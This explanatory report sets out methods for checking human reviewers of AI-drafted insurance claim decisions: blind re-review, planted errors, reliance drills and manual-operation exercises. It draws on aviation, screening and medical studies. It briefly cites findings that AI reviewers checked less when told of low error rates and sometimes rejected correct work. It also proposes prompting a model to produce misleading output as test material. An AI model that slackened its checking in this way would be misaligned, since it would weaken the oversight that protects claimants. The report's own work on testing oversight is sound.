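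5. If the result crosses a threshold that management set before the draw, management takes a step that it also chose in advance, such as cutting the number of files per reviewer.
6. When the law or the insurer's policy changes, senior staff decide the affected reference claims again and record the date, so that nobody mistakes a new rule for a change in the reviewers.

Without the reference set, the judges could drift too, as NASA's engineers did, and come to accept weak reasons for refusal. If they no longer reach the agreed outcomes on the reference claims, the office has to resolve the discrepancy before using their decisions to assess anyone else.

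The office can also collect information between samples that takes less work to gather. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI developers log each defect in AI-generated work according to when someone found it: during review, after review or once the work was in use. A claims office could record whether a reviewer, a judge or a claimant's appeal exposed each error. A growing share found on appeal would be a bad sign, but the log would omit errors that nobody found.

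Management can base the threshold on estimates of the harm at different catch rates. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) does this for a US food-assistance programme. Its simulation assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors that an AI flags. With AI flags and ordinary review combined, 24 jurisdictions would reach the target for payment errors if reviewers corrected 60% instead, and 27 would if they corrected all of them. These results come from a model, but an insurer could do the same calculation with its own costs.

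### How many cases to judge

Errors are rare, which makes the catch rate expensive to measure. A random sample of 500 drafts contains only about 10 wrong ones, and the catch rate depends on those 10 alone. If reviewers caught 8 of them, the estimate is 80%, with a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 10) ≈ 0.126.

The 95% margin is about twice the standard error, or 25 percentage points either way. A method better suited to small samples gives a range from 44% to 97%. An office that announced a catch rate of 80% on this basis would know little more than that its reviewers were paying some attention.

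The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of errors. To reduce it to 10 points, the judges would need about 60 errors, and so about 3,000 drafts. A margin of 5 points would take more than 12,000 drafts, more than the office handles in a month. If a fresh decision takes 20 minutes, even 500 drafts require about 167 hours, or roughly a month of one person's time.

A small sample is more useful as an alarm than as a measurement. The office could agree to act if five or more errors in the sample reached claimants. In 500 drafts, it would expect two such errors at the launch catch rate, four if the catch rate had fallen to 60%, and six if it had fallen to 40%. The rule would give a false alarm about 5% of the time. It would detect the fall to 40% about 70% of the time, but the fall to 60% only about 37%.

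Pooling four quarterly samples into one of 2,000, with a threshold of 13 escaped errors, would detect the fall to 60% about 80% of the time, with a false alarm rate of about 6%. The office would have to wait a year for the result. The alarm would also go off if the AI got worse while the reviewers stayed the same, but claimants would need help in that case too.

The office can measure more precisely by sampling more heavily from the kinds of claims that often contain errors, then weighting the results to represent the whole month. It can also plant known errors among the drafts. This provides more tests at lower cost, but it covers only mistakes that someone thought to plant.

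### Signals from the reviewers' own work

Blind re-review is slow, so an office will want earlier signs of trouble. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) proposes several. Managers could check whether review time falls while approval rates stay the same, or fails to rise when the work gets more complex. They could also check whether reviewers disagree with the AI less often as they tire. Another sign is whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes are higher, on the view that a lack of questions probably means they are no longer reviewing the work.

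Shorter review times can accompany either worse or better review. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence from patent offices, where promotions that cut an examiner's hours per application led to less searching, more patents granted and lower average patent validity. But *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found that people checking court cases with an AI assistant spent over 25% less time on each requirement and were more accurate. It is also a mistake to treat response time as review time, because response time includes waiting. In the study by Yu and colleagues, code reviewers' median response time rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours, probably because the work sat longer in a queue.

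Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that reviewers record their own view before they see the AI's recommendation. This stops the AI's answer from anchoring theirs and leaves a record for later audits. Doing it for every claim would use up much of the time the AI was supposed to save. The claims office could require it for a random 5% of files. This would produce 500 decisions a month made independently of the AI, though the reviewers' own judgement may have drifted.

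The paper warns that all such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the data to appraise staff. The monitoring is also subject to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less informative once people have a reason to aim at it. A reviewer who must spend four minutes on each file can leave it open while answering email, and one who must disagree with 2% of drafts can reword two in every hundred. Staff have less reason to game these signals if the office uses them only to decide when to run a blind sample early. The paper is a position paper and does not test whether the signals track the catch rate.

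When a sample reveals a problem, what the office tells its reviewers may affect how well they catch errors. In an experiment by Vicente and Matute, people followed fewer of an AI's wrong suggestions after reading that it was wrong 20% of the time than after reading that it was right 80% of the time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) found that an AI model acting as a reviewer looked up about seven fewer items per draft when it was told the error rate was 3% than when it was told the true rate of 30%. Human reviewers might respond differently, but an office that still quotes its launch error rate after the system has changed risks the same drop in checking.

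None of these studies followed an organization that re-measured its reviewers and compared its catch rate with that of an organization that didn't. Gaube and colleagues list evaluating oversight among the field's open problems. Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers behind the teacher experiment, told Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that people tend to assume oversight works and don't test it. The case for blind re-review therefore depends on the quality of the information it produces, which managers may or may not use.

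### When the AI is better than the judges

So far the judges' decisions have served as the correct answers. That breaks down if the AI makes fewer mistakes than they do.

Suppose the judges are wrong on 5% of claims, while the AI is still wrong on 2%. In a sample of 500, the AI has made about 10 errors and the judges wrongly reject about 25 of its sound drafts, so the office would count 35 errors. Reviewers who caught 8 of the 10 real errors and rightly approved the 25 sound drafts would appear to have a catch rate of 23%. Reviewers who wrongly overrode the AI on the same drafts as the judges would score much better, so training staff on these results would teach them to make the judges' mistakes.

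To settle the disagreements, two experienced people could examine the 35 disputed claims. They would see both answers in random order, without knowing which came from the AI, and cite the policy clause and the document that support each decision. Reviewing 35 files adds little to the work of reviewing 500. The procedure will not find errors that the judge and the AI both made, though an appeal or a late document may reveal some of them.

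Judges may also do better with the AI's help. In the study of default judgments, which are rulings against defendants who didn't respond, the assisted reviewers improved their accuracy by 6.0%, so a blind decision there would have been the weaker standard. Vicente and Matute found that an AI's suggestions misled people, but their AI was designed to make systematic errors on a task people could do well alone. An office that doesn't know whether its AI helps or misleads judges can have them record a blind decision first, then revise it after seeing the AI's answer. Comparing the two decisions in the disputed cases would show which effect the AI had.

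If a second AI is used as the judge, someone has to measure its reviews too. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examined 4,551 judgements by AI overseers on compliance tasks and found that elaborate records of how the work was done led some overseers to confidently reject correct work.

If the AI is better than the people checking it, their review may do harm. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that giving professional radiologists an AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average, partly because they gave the predictions too little weight, which is the opposite of complacency. Giving them information about the patient that the AI lacked did improve their performance. An earlier version of the paper concludes that, unless radiologists can correct their mistakes in using the predictions, it is usually best to give a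 case to either a person or the AI alone, rather than to a person assisted by the AI.

The claims office can check whether its reviewers correct more errors than they introduce. If they wrongly change 1% of correct drafts, at launch they correct 160 errors a month and introduce 98, which leaves claimants better off. If a new model is wrong only 0.5% of the time, the same reviewers correct 40 errors a month and introduce about 100. In that case, unless the law requires a person to review every claim, the office would do better to assign reviewers only to files where they know something the AI doesn't, such as what a claimant said on the telephone. It would still need the blind samples, because with nobody reviewing the other files, it would have almost no other way to learn that the model had become worse.

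## Planting known errors to test reviewers

A planted error, also called a seeded error or canary, is a known mistake that someone puts among AI outputs to see whether reviewers notice it. Planting errors avoids most of the work of blind re-review, because the organization already knows the right answer and only has to record whether the reviewer corrected the draft.

An office can plant errors to measure its reviewers' attention or to raise it, but these aims conflict. Measuring attention calls for few planted errors, because the measurement should change reviewers' behaviour as little as possible. Raising attention takes many, so that reviewers have something to find. An office that plants many errors and treats the result as a measurement may report a higher catch rate than its reviewers would reach without the planted errors.

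### Why people miss rare targets

Planting errors might raise reviewers' attention by making errors less rare. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is known as the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, warned that it could affect people who look for knives in luggage or tumours in mammograms. When they cut the share of trials that contained a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites experiments in which untrained searchers missed 40% or more of targets that appeared in at most 10% of trials.

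Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of an urban hospital over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed about as rare as usual. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the later session, according to a summary titled *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. Rarity was not the only difference between the two settings, since no patient's treatment depended on the later session. The study also shows that a hospital can plant known cases in its daily work.

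The rarity of each kind of target seems to matter, not just the overall rate. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a study of a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the 30 items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If the claims office's AI misreads one flood clause in 10 drafts a month, reviewers could catch 80% of all errors and still miss most of those ten.

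Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that rarity made people much more inclined to answer that no target was present, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations, but had no reliable effect on how well people could tell a target from a harmless item. The true shift may be smaller, because smaller studies tended to report more extreme effects, which can be a sign of publication bias. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people from the general population and attributed the misses to drifting attention.

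Nearly all this evidence comes from people searching images, and it may not fully apply to people reading letters. Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands is more similar to reviewing AI output, but it did not compare rare commands with common ones.

### Whether planted targets help people find real ones

If people miss targets because targets are rare, adding more should help. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested several remedies in 2007 and had the most success with bursts of frequent targets. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes the method. Participants looked for weapons in 1,000 X-ray images of luggage, 2% of which contained one. At intervals the researchers inserted blocks of 40 images, half of them with a weapon, and told participants after each image whether they had been right. Participants then missed weapons no more often in the rare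 stretches than in the frequent ones, but they also raised more false alarms. The effect of a burst tends to wear off within a few dozen images.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, scattered planted targets through the work. In one experiment, 81 students searched screens of letters for a T among Ls or an O among Qs, and each target appeared on 10% of the screens. When the researchers added 50 planted targets to 150 ordinary screens, detection on the ordinary screens rose from 68.7% to 74.4%.

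In another experiment, students who saw planted targets of only one kind became better at finding that kind but no better at finding the other. Eye tracking in a further experiment showed that students looked first at letters resembling the target the researchers planted most often, which may explain the result. If the same holds for claims, an office that plants only wrongful refusals will make its reviewers better at catching those but no better at catching payments to the wrong person. The catch rate on planted errors would rise, and the manager might mistake that for general improvement.

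Chen and Howe's own results are less encouraging. In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read every breast-screening mammogram. Chen and Howe asked whether one reader could do better if the time saved went into extra images that always contained a target. The extra images raised the share with a target from 4% to 44%. In their more realistic experiment, participants looked for blurred discs that stood in for tumours. With the extra images, they found more of the real targets, but their false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20% of the images without a target. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. Their participants were mostly students, and only 14 people did the initial searching.

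The two sets of results probably differ because of the task. A T is easy to tell from an L once someone looks at it, and false alarms in Becker's experiments stayed below about 2%. A blurred disc looks much like the noise around it, so people who become more willing to report one will also report more that aren't there. Some errors in claims are easy to recognise on inspection, such as a payment that exceeds the policy limit, while others are hard to tell from correct decisions, such as a wrong judgement about whether a storm or old age damaged a roof.

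At the claims office, a small rise in false alarms would cancel the benefit of planting errors. If planting raised the catch rate on real errors by 10 percentage points, reviewers would correct 20 more of the month's 200 wrong drafts. But they would also wrongly change 20 more of the 9,800 sound drafts if their false alarm rate rose by just over 0.2 percentage points.

Feedback can help or harm reviewers, depending on which items it follows. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift towards answering "absent" in studies that gave feedback after every trial, probably because nearly all of it confirmed that there was nothing to find. When Becker and colleagues planted targets without giving feedback, students got better at finding only the kind planted often. When feedback was given, only on the planted targets, students also got somewhat better at finding the kind planted less often. An office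 should therefore tell a reviewer at once about each planted error, but not regularly send messages that ordinary drafts were fine.

### Fictional threats at the airport

Airports have planted fake threats in the real work of baggage screeners since at least 2005, through a system called threat image projection. Software merges a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb with the X-ray of a passenger's actual bag, adjusting colour and brightness to match. If the screener reports the threat, the system immediately reveals that it was fake. The system also records each screener's hit rate, the share of fake threats they detect. Many countries require airports to use threat image projection. At many airports, an EU regulation requires screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate to take remedial training and pass a test before returning to work.

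Published hit rates are roughly 80% to 90%. According to Becker and colleagues, earlier research found that detection rose in airports that adopted the system compared with airports that did not, and that screeners found the work more engaging. But the airports may have differed in other ways, and outsiders can't check the result against operating data because the system's performance figures are classified.

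Screeners may not detect real threats as often as fictional ones. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) took 600 images from the machines at a European airport where the average hit rate was 88%. They had 51 professional screeners rate the images, with at least 12 rating each one. After they corrected for the extra missed images in their sample, 24% of the images had visible flaws, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. In 26%, the scenario was implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse where anyone would see it, and 34% had at least one of these problems.

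Unrealistic images are generally easier to detect, so the researchers conclude that the hit rate probably overstates how well screeners find real threats. They still consider it useful for comparing screeners, because those who do better on fictional threats also do better on a certification test. Similarly, in the claims office, a catch rate of 80% on planted errors might not mean that reviewers catch 80% of real ones, but a fall to 60% on planted errors of the same difficulty would still be a warning.

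The study also suggests how to make planted errors more convincing. When the software placed a threat among loose items in a tray, 65% of the images had at least one problem, compared with 8% when it placed the threat inside a bag. A cluttered image gives the software more plausible places to put a threat. A claims office would therefore plant errors more often in long, complicated files than in simple ones. It should still plant some in simple files, because reviewers who learn that simple files never contain a test have a reason to skim them.

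### The reliance drill

In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) adapt the idea to people who use AI. They define over-reliance as following an AI's advice on a problem the person would solve better alone. A reliance drill deliberately makes the AI's output worse and records whether the user follows it anyway. Their main example is a doctor who uses AI to draft emails to patients.

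1. **Choose the mistake.** It should be serious enough to matter but not obvious. For the doctor, any error that could harm a patient's health qualifies. Where speed also matters, managers have to judge how bad an answer must be before a slower human answer would be better. If they can't say, they can plant mistakes of varying severity and see which ones get through.
2. **Assess the risk.** An unannounced drill during normal work gives the most realistic result, but it could coincide with an emergency. Doctors could have the power to suspend drills, and in settings such as nuclear command the drill should take place only in a training environment.
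3. **Run the drill.** Perhaps one email in a thousand contains a small medical mistake, and the system blocks it if the doctor tries to send it.
4. **Look for side effects.** Investigators correct any harm, check whether staff have become anxious or too distrustful of the AI, and explain the exercise afterwards.
5. **Respond to the result.** A warning comes first, followed by training for people who keep missing errors. If many people fail, the organization should change the process, add safeguards or even withdraw the AI.

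Most planted errors can't show whether a reviewer relied too much on the AI under this definition. Suppose a reviewer approves an AI draft that misreads a policy exclusion. He has relied too much on the AI only if he would have read the exclusion correctly without the draft. If he would have misread it anyway, he needs training in policy wording, and a reminder to trust the AI less won't help. The office can distinguish the two cases by giving some reviewers the same file without the draft.

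Hunter and colleagues propose the reliance drill but report no results from running one. They outline a randomized trial in which at least about 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 hard questions in an hour. One group would work without AI, another would have AI advice, and a third would have the same advice plus one or two planted mistakes with feedback. The drill would have worked if the third group followed less of the AI's bad advice than the second, but a fall in the third group's overall score would mean the students had become too suspicious. Because the trial would last only an hour, it could not show whether drills hold off a decline that takes a year.

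The closest existing practice in offices is the phishing simulation, in which an employer sends its staff fake scam emails to see who falls for them. Large organizations often run these themselves, and smaller ones hire specialists. Hunter and colleagues see this arrangement as a business model for reliance drills. They admit the parallel is imperfect. An employee can pass a phishing test by ignoring the email, but a claims reviewer has to decide every file, and a reviewer who objects to everything does harm.

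### Two hundred planted errors a month

Suppose the claims office adds 200 files with planted errors to the month's 10,000 drafts. If reviewers catch 80% of them, the standard error is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) ≈ 0.028,

so the 95% margin is about 6 percentage points either way. To learn as much from real errors, the judges in a blind re-review would have to decide all 10,000 claims. The planted files add only 2% to the reviewers' workload, though someone has to write them.

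Planting errors can also inflate the measured catch rate, which is harder to notice. With the planted errors included, reviewers see 400 errors in 10,200 drafts, so the error rate rises from 2% to about 4%. The prevalence effect suggests that they will catch a larger share of errors for that reason alone. In the experiment by Becker and colleagues with 81 students, planted targets also doubled the share of screens with a target, from 20% to 40%, and detection rose by about 6 percentage points. If claims reviewers responded to the same extent, an office that would catch 74% of errors without planting would report about 80%.

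If the office plants 200 errors every month, reviewers really do catch more errors for as long as the planting continues, at least errors like the planted ones. If it plants them only in an annual test month, the result overstates how carefully reviewers work for the rest of the year. An office that mainly wants a measurement can plant fewer errors and wait longer for the result. The table assumes a catch rate of 80%.

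| Planted errors a month | Error rate reviewers meet | Margin after one month | Margin after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.2% | 18 points | 5 points |
| 50 | 2.5% | 11 points | 3 points |
| 200 | 3.9% | 6 points | 2 points |

Planting 20 errors a month barely changes the reviewers' work, and after a year it measures their catch rate about as precisely as planting 200 in a single month. But the yearly figure is an average, so it can hide a decline. If the catch rate falls steadily from 90% to 70% between January and December, the office will report 80%.

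The figures are far less informative about individual reviewers. If the office has 20 reviewers, each sees ten planted errors a month. If every reviewer has a true catch rate of 80%, then in a typical month about two will catch all ten, and two or three will catch six or fewer. A manager could easily praise the first group and send the second for retraining, although only luck separates them. If the office required everyone to catch at least seven each month, about four in five of these equally good reviewers would fail at least once during the year.

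The same problem affects any airport that judges screeners by a monthly hit rate, unless each screener sees many fictional threats. Pooling results over a year solves it. By then, each claims reviewer has faced 120 planted errors and the margin has shrunk to about 7 points, small enough to identify someone who catches only half. Until then, the office should use the results to judge the team.

The office also has to keep planted errors out of its other statistics. If reviewers correct 160 planted drafts as well as 160 real ones, the override rate almost doubles, to 3.1%, and someone who doesn't know about the test may conclude that the AI has gotten worse.

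### Keeping the test safe and believable

If reviewers catch 80% of the planted errors, they will still approve 40 a month, and each could deny a claimant money they are owed. The office can't rely on someone remembering to retrieve these drafts, so the software should tag every planted draft and block its release, whatever the reviewer decides. Even then, the claimant has to wait while the office prepares the correct decision.

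Wholly invented claims remove this risk because there is no claimant to harm. Airports do something similar when the screening system shows a ready-made image of a whole bag with a threat inside. Experts can check these images for realism beforehand, but the method works only where screeners can't see the real bag and notice that it doesn't match. A reviewer who telephones the claimant or looks up the policy will likewise discover the test, so careful reviewers are the most likely to notice it. To prepare for such checks, the office could set up a working telephone number and a dummy policy record.

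Staff may also feel trapped. Hunter and colleagues warn that people who expect a trick at any moment may become anxious, and that some may switch to AI tools their employer doesn't monitor. A claims office could announce that it plants errors and explain why, without saying which files contain them. Chen and Howe told participants about the planted targets in advance, reasoning that a clinic couldn't deceive its radiologists, and participants still found more real targets. The experience of the airport screeners who found their work more engaging suggests that staff won't necessarily resent the tests, although much depends on whether they are punished for failing.

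Reviewers may learn to recognize the planted errors. Riz à Porta and colleagues cite an ethnographer who found that airport screeners identified some fake threats because they looked artificial. Planting threats could do more harm than good if screeners begin looking for signs of a fake instead of weapons. The claims office can check whether its planted errors are recognizable by mixing 50 of them with 50 real errors from past files and asking an experienced reviewer to sort them. Someone guessing will get about 50 right and rarely more than 60. A higher score means that the planted errors have a recognizable style and need replacing.

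A planted error can also look natural without resembling the mistakes the AI makes. Hunter and colleagues suggest telling a language model to mislead the user. In their example, a small OpenAI model that normally answered a heart question correctly gave a false diagnosis with a confident explanation. This method can quickly produce hundreds of errors, but they may differ from the mistakes the model makes unprompted. The experiments by Becker and colleagues suggest that practice on the wrong kind of error doesn't transfer.

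A better source is the office's own record of errors found through appeals and blind re-review. Staff can change the names and amounts and put the same mistake into a new file. They would need to update the collection whenever the developer updates the model, because the model's typical errors may change.

The office can use its blind samples to check whether planted errors are about as hard to catch as real ones. A year's sample of 2,000 drafts contains about 40 real errors, so the catch rate on them has a margin of error of 12 percentage points or more, which is too wide to reveal a small difference. But if reviewers catch 80% of the planted errors and only half of the real ones, the planted errors are too easy to catch, and the manager should use the lower figure.

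## Practising the work without the AI

Blind re-review and planted errors measure how well people check an AI system's output, but they don't show whether those people could still do the work themselves. A manual-operation exercise, a planned period when staff work without the AI, can show this and may also help them keep the ability.

An organization might run such an exercise to preserve each person's skill, to keep people attentive enough to supervise the AI, or to prove it can carry on if the AI becomes unavailable. Achieving one of these doesn't guarantee the others. A claims reviewer may know how to decide a claim and still skim the AI's drafts, and a team of skilled and careful reviewers may be too small to handle a month's claims by hand.

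| Aim | What the exercise involves | Sign of success |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Staff decide whole cases from the original file, and someone scores the decisions | The unaided error rate stays at its baseline |
| Attention | Staff work unaided for short spells during an ordinary day | They then catch more errors in the AI's output |
| Continuity | A whole team loses the AI but keeps its deadlines | Urgent cases still get a decision on time |

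### Colonoscopy before and after AI

A prominent warning about lost skill comes from a study of four endoscopy centres in Poland, summarized in HMP Global's *AI Exposure May Reduce Polyp Detection Skills in Endoscopists* (2025). Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined how often doctors found adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. At the end of 2021, the centres introduced an AI system that points out possible adenomas during the examination. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor had the AI's help.

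Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without the AI before and after the centres introduced it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study had no comparison group. The researchers accounted for patients' age and sex, but after the change the doctors may have had busier schedules, or patients who were healthier in other ways. Results in the months before the change may also have been unusually good. Data from similar centres that never adopted the AI would help rule out some of these explanations.

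Even if the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. According to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026), each of them had performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies, and three months is a short time to forget how. The researchers suggest that people who are used to AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. If they are right, regular feedback on unaided results may work better than practice, which is what someone who has lost a skill needs.

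The doctors also kept practising without the AI. They performed those 648 examinations unaided in three months, and their detection rate still fell. It might have fallen further if they had used the AI every day, but if the AI caused the decline, working unaided on some days did not prevent it.

In June 2026 Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that more studies were needed to confirm the effect and that there was no established solution to deskilling. Mori also led the task force behind the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy's position on training, *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* (Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, 2025). The curriculum asks doctors to have basic competence in standard endoscopy before they use AI, and centres to monitor measures such as the adenoma detection rate before, during and after adoption.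 If the results are bad, a centre may consider withdrawing the system.

The task force does not recommend in any of its good-practice statements that doctors practise regularly without AI. It comes closest in remarking that a washout period, a time without the AI, might be needed to observe the system's effect on doctors' own ability. That would measure a decline without necessarily preventing one. The statements are expert opinion, because the task force found no prospective studies that it could grade.

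### People who let the AI do the exercise

Randomized experiments can show more clearly whether AI help makes people worse at working without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments, with 1,222 people recruited online. One group solved problems with GPT-5, an OpenAI model, available in a sidebar. The researchers then removed it without warning and set three more problems. The control group solved the same problems without AI throughout. The table gives the results for the last three problems, after 10 to 15 minutes in all.

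| Task | People analysed | Solved after AI help | Solved by control group | Skipped after AI help | Skipped by control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 307 | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 16-point gap in the top row probably overstates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but members of the AI group could pass by asking the AI for answers. This removed 25% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group, so the remaining controls were probably better at fractions than the AI group to begin with. When the researchers instead screened people with a short test before the AI appeared, the gap shrank to 6 points, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

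The control group had also just practised 11 or 12 fraction problems, while many people in the AI group had practised few. In the experiment with the pretest, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and those people solved 65% of the final problems. People who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. People in the AI group chose how to use it, so other differences between them could explain this gap. But the gap fits the view that people do worse later when they stop attempting problems themselves.

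These experiments provide strong evidence of a short-term effect, but little evidence about experienced staff, who learned their work before the AI arrived. Participants received the same pay however many problems they solved. The researchers did not test them again later, so the effect could disappear by the next day.

New staff face a different risk, that of never acquiring the skill. Scientific American reports a randomized trial at Anthropic in which 52 software engineers completed a basic coding task. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz about what they had learned, while those without averaged 67%. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* describes students who could ask an AI for help whenever they liked while learning a game. They still performed worse weeks after the training ended.

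A manual-operation exercise can't preserve an ability that someone never had, so the claims office could have new reviewers decide claims unaided until they reach a set standard, and only then give them the AI's drafts. It is unclear how long the unaided period should last. Even in endoscopy, Mori and colleagues say the evidence is too limited to recommend when trainees should start using AI.

### Hand-flying and navigation

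Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades, and some of their skills have held up much better than others. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) describes a study in which Stephen Casner of NASA and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours but had very little recent experience flying with neither the autopilot nor the flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to steer.

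The pilots could still fly the aircraft well by hand. On the approach to the runway, no pilot strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude. They had more trouble holding their speed during a missed approach, the busy phase in which a pilot abandons a landing and climbs away.

The 16 pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight management computer, which stores the route. Only one completed this part without a significant error. Seven incorrectly announced the point for beginning a missed approach, and six then failed to fly the published heading.

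The researchers also made instruments fail without warning. Nearly every pilot noticed something was wrong, but when a heading indicator failed, only 56% worked out the problem. Pilots who had practised with puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better than others, possibly because that training covered only a few familiar failures.

Casner and colleagues observed these pilots at one point in their careers, so they could not measure how much ability each had lost. But their results fit a 1971 study, also described by Werfelman, in which pilots who had not flown for four months kept most of their hand-eye skills but became significantly worse at recalling procedures, doing mental calculations and recognizing abnormal situations.

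*Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), a report funded by the US Federal Aviation Administration, compared these thinking skills in 24 pilots on a simulated flight. Eight had flown recently, eight had been away from flying for 6 to 12 months and eight for 12 to 24 months. Knowledge of how the automated systems worked and interacted seemed to fade more than knowledge of basic flight control. The pilots' ability to collect information, combine it and make estimates seemed more vulnerable than their ability to plan.

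These findings are tentative because each group had only eight pilots and the analysis was largely qualitative. Half of all the pilots had trouble programming a holding pattern, regardless of how long they had been away. Lubold and colleagues cite research showing that cognitive skills can deteriorate with time away from a task, including a 1998 meta-analysis of skill decay by Arthur and colleagues. Such findings may not apply to a claims reviewer, who handles claims every day but rarely decides one from scratch.

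If claims work resembles flying in this respect, the office should concentrate on the parts that require thought. Reviewers would practise reading the original file, noticing missing documents and working out which policy clause applies. The AI could still write the letters, because claimants would suffer little harm if reviewers became slower at typing them. The cases should also vary, since practice on a few familiar problems did not seem to help the pilots.

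### Leaving the choice to the captain

The FAA wants pilots to practise flying by hand during ordinary flights as well as in simulators. Its non-binding advisory circular *Flightpath Management* (2022) notes that pilots usually fly by hand only during takeoff and landing. It advises airlines to encourage pilots to hand-fly the whole departure and arrival at least periodically, and potentially an entire flight. It also recommends that pilots try different combinations of automation, such as flying with the autopilot off and the flight director on.

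The captain decides when to fly by hand, considering factors such as weather, traffic, time of day and the crew's experience. The FAA advises against blanket rules, such as always flying by hand on clear days. It also advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless validated scientific evidence supports them.

This discretion lets captains avoid practising at dangerous moments, but it also makes practice easy to put off when they are tired or behind schedule. Over time, pilots could end up doing very little hand-flying even though the policy encourages it. The FAA also recommends that airlines regularly evaluate pilots' manual flying in unexpected situations, because pilots may know the standard exercises too well for these to reveal their true ability.

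A claims office needs less discretion over when to practise, because it doesn't have to work around the weather and the manager can choose a quiet morning in advance. It can therefore use a fixed schedule, which will keep the practice going after people lose interest. Switching off different parts of the automation also applies here. Reviewers could have the AI's summary of the file but not its recommendation in one session, and neither in another. If they do well with the summary and badly without it, the office knows which skill to work on.

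### Ten minutes of manual control

Short spells of unaided work may also make people better at supervising automation. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in a flight simulation (*Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, 1996). Participants steered and managed fuel while an automated system monitored the engines, and they had to notice when that system failed. The experiment had three 30-minute sessions. In the middle of the second, some participants took over the engine task for ten minutes.

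During the first 40 minutes, all the groups were poor at detecting the automation's failures. After the ten minutes of manual control, the participants who had taken over detected significantly more of them. The researchers also tried giving manual control only to people whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard, and their detection improved too.

The comparison groups kept the automation on throughout, so any change of task might have had the same effect as manual control. The experiment also ended within an hour of the ten-minute spell, so it can't show how long the improvement lasts. Watching for engine failures is also simpler than judging whether an AI has misread an insurance policy.

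The claims office could test, at little cost, whether deciding a claim without the AI affects how well reviewers catch errors. Each day, the software would randomly choose half of the reviewers to decide one claim without the AI at midday. The office would then compare the share of planted errors each group caught that afternoon. If 100 of each month's 200 planted errors appeared in the afternoon, six months would provide about 300 per group, enough to detect a difference of 10 percentage points.

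How work is divided between the AI and the reviewer may also matter. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) found that people in a simulated air traffic control task were quicker to resolve conflicts the automation had missed if it normally did less of the work for them. An insurer could apply this by having the AI list the relevant clauses and documents and leaving the decision to the reviewer. The insurer would lose some of the time savings every day, whereas an exercise takes time only when it is held.

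### When the AI is unavailable

Individual practice won't show whether the organization could cope without the system. Hospitals that rely on electronic records rehearse for downtime, when the computers are unavailable. In a drill, a ward might switch to paper forms and printed medication lists, carry test requests by hand, and enter everything into the computer afterwards. A drill can expose problems that skilled staff can't solve by themselves, such as forms that are missing or records that nobody enters once the system is back.

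A claims office could run a similar drill:

1. The manager switches off the AI for one team for a morning, including its file summaries and letter drafting, and leaves the team's deadlines in place.
2. The team uses only the written fallback procedure. Anyone who has to ask how something works notes down the question.
3. An observer records how long each claim takes, and whether the team handles urgent claims first.
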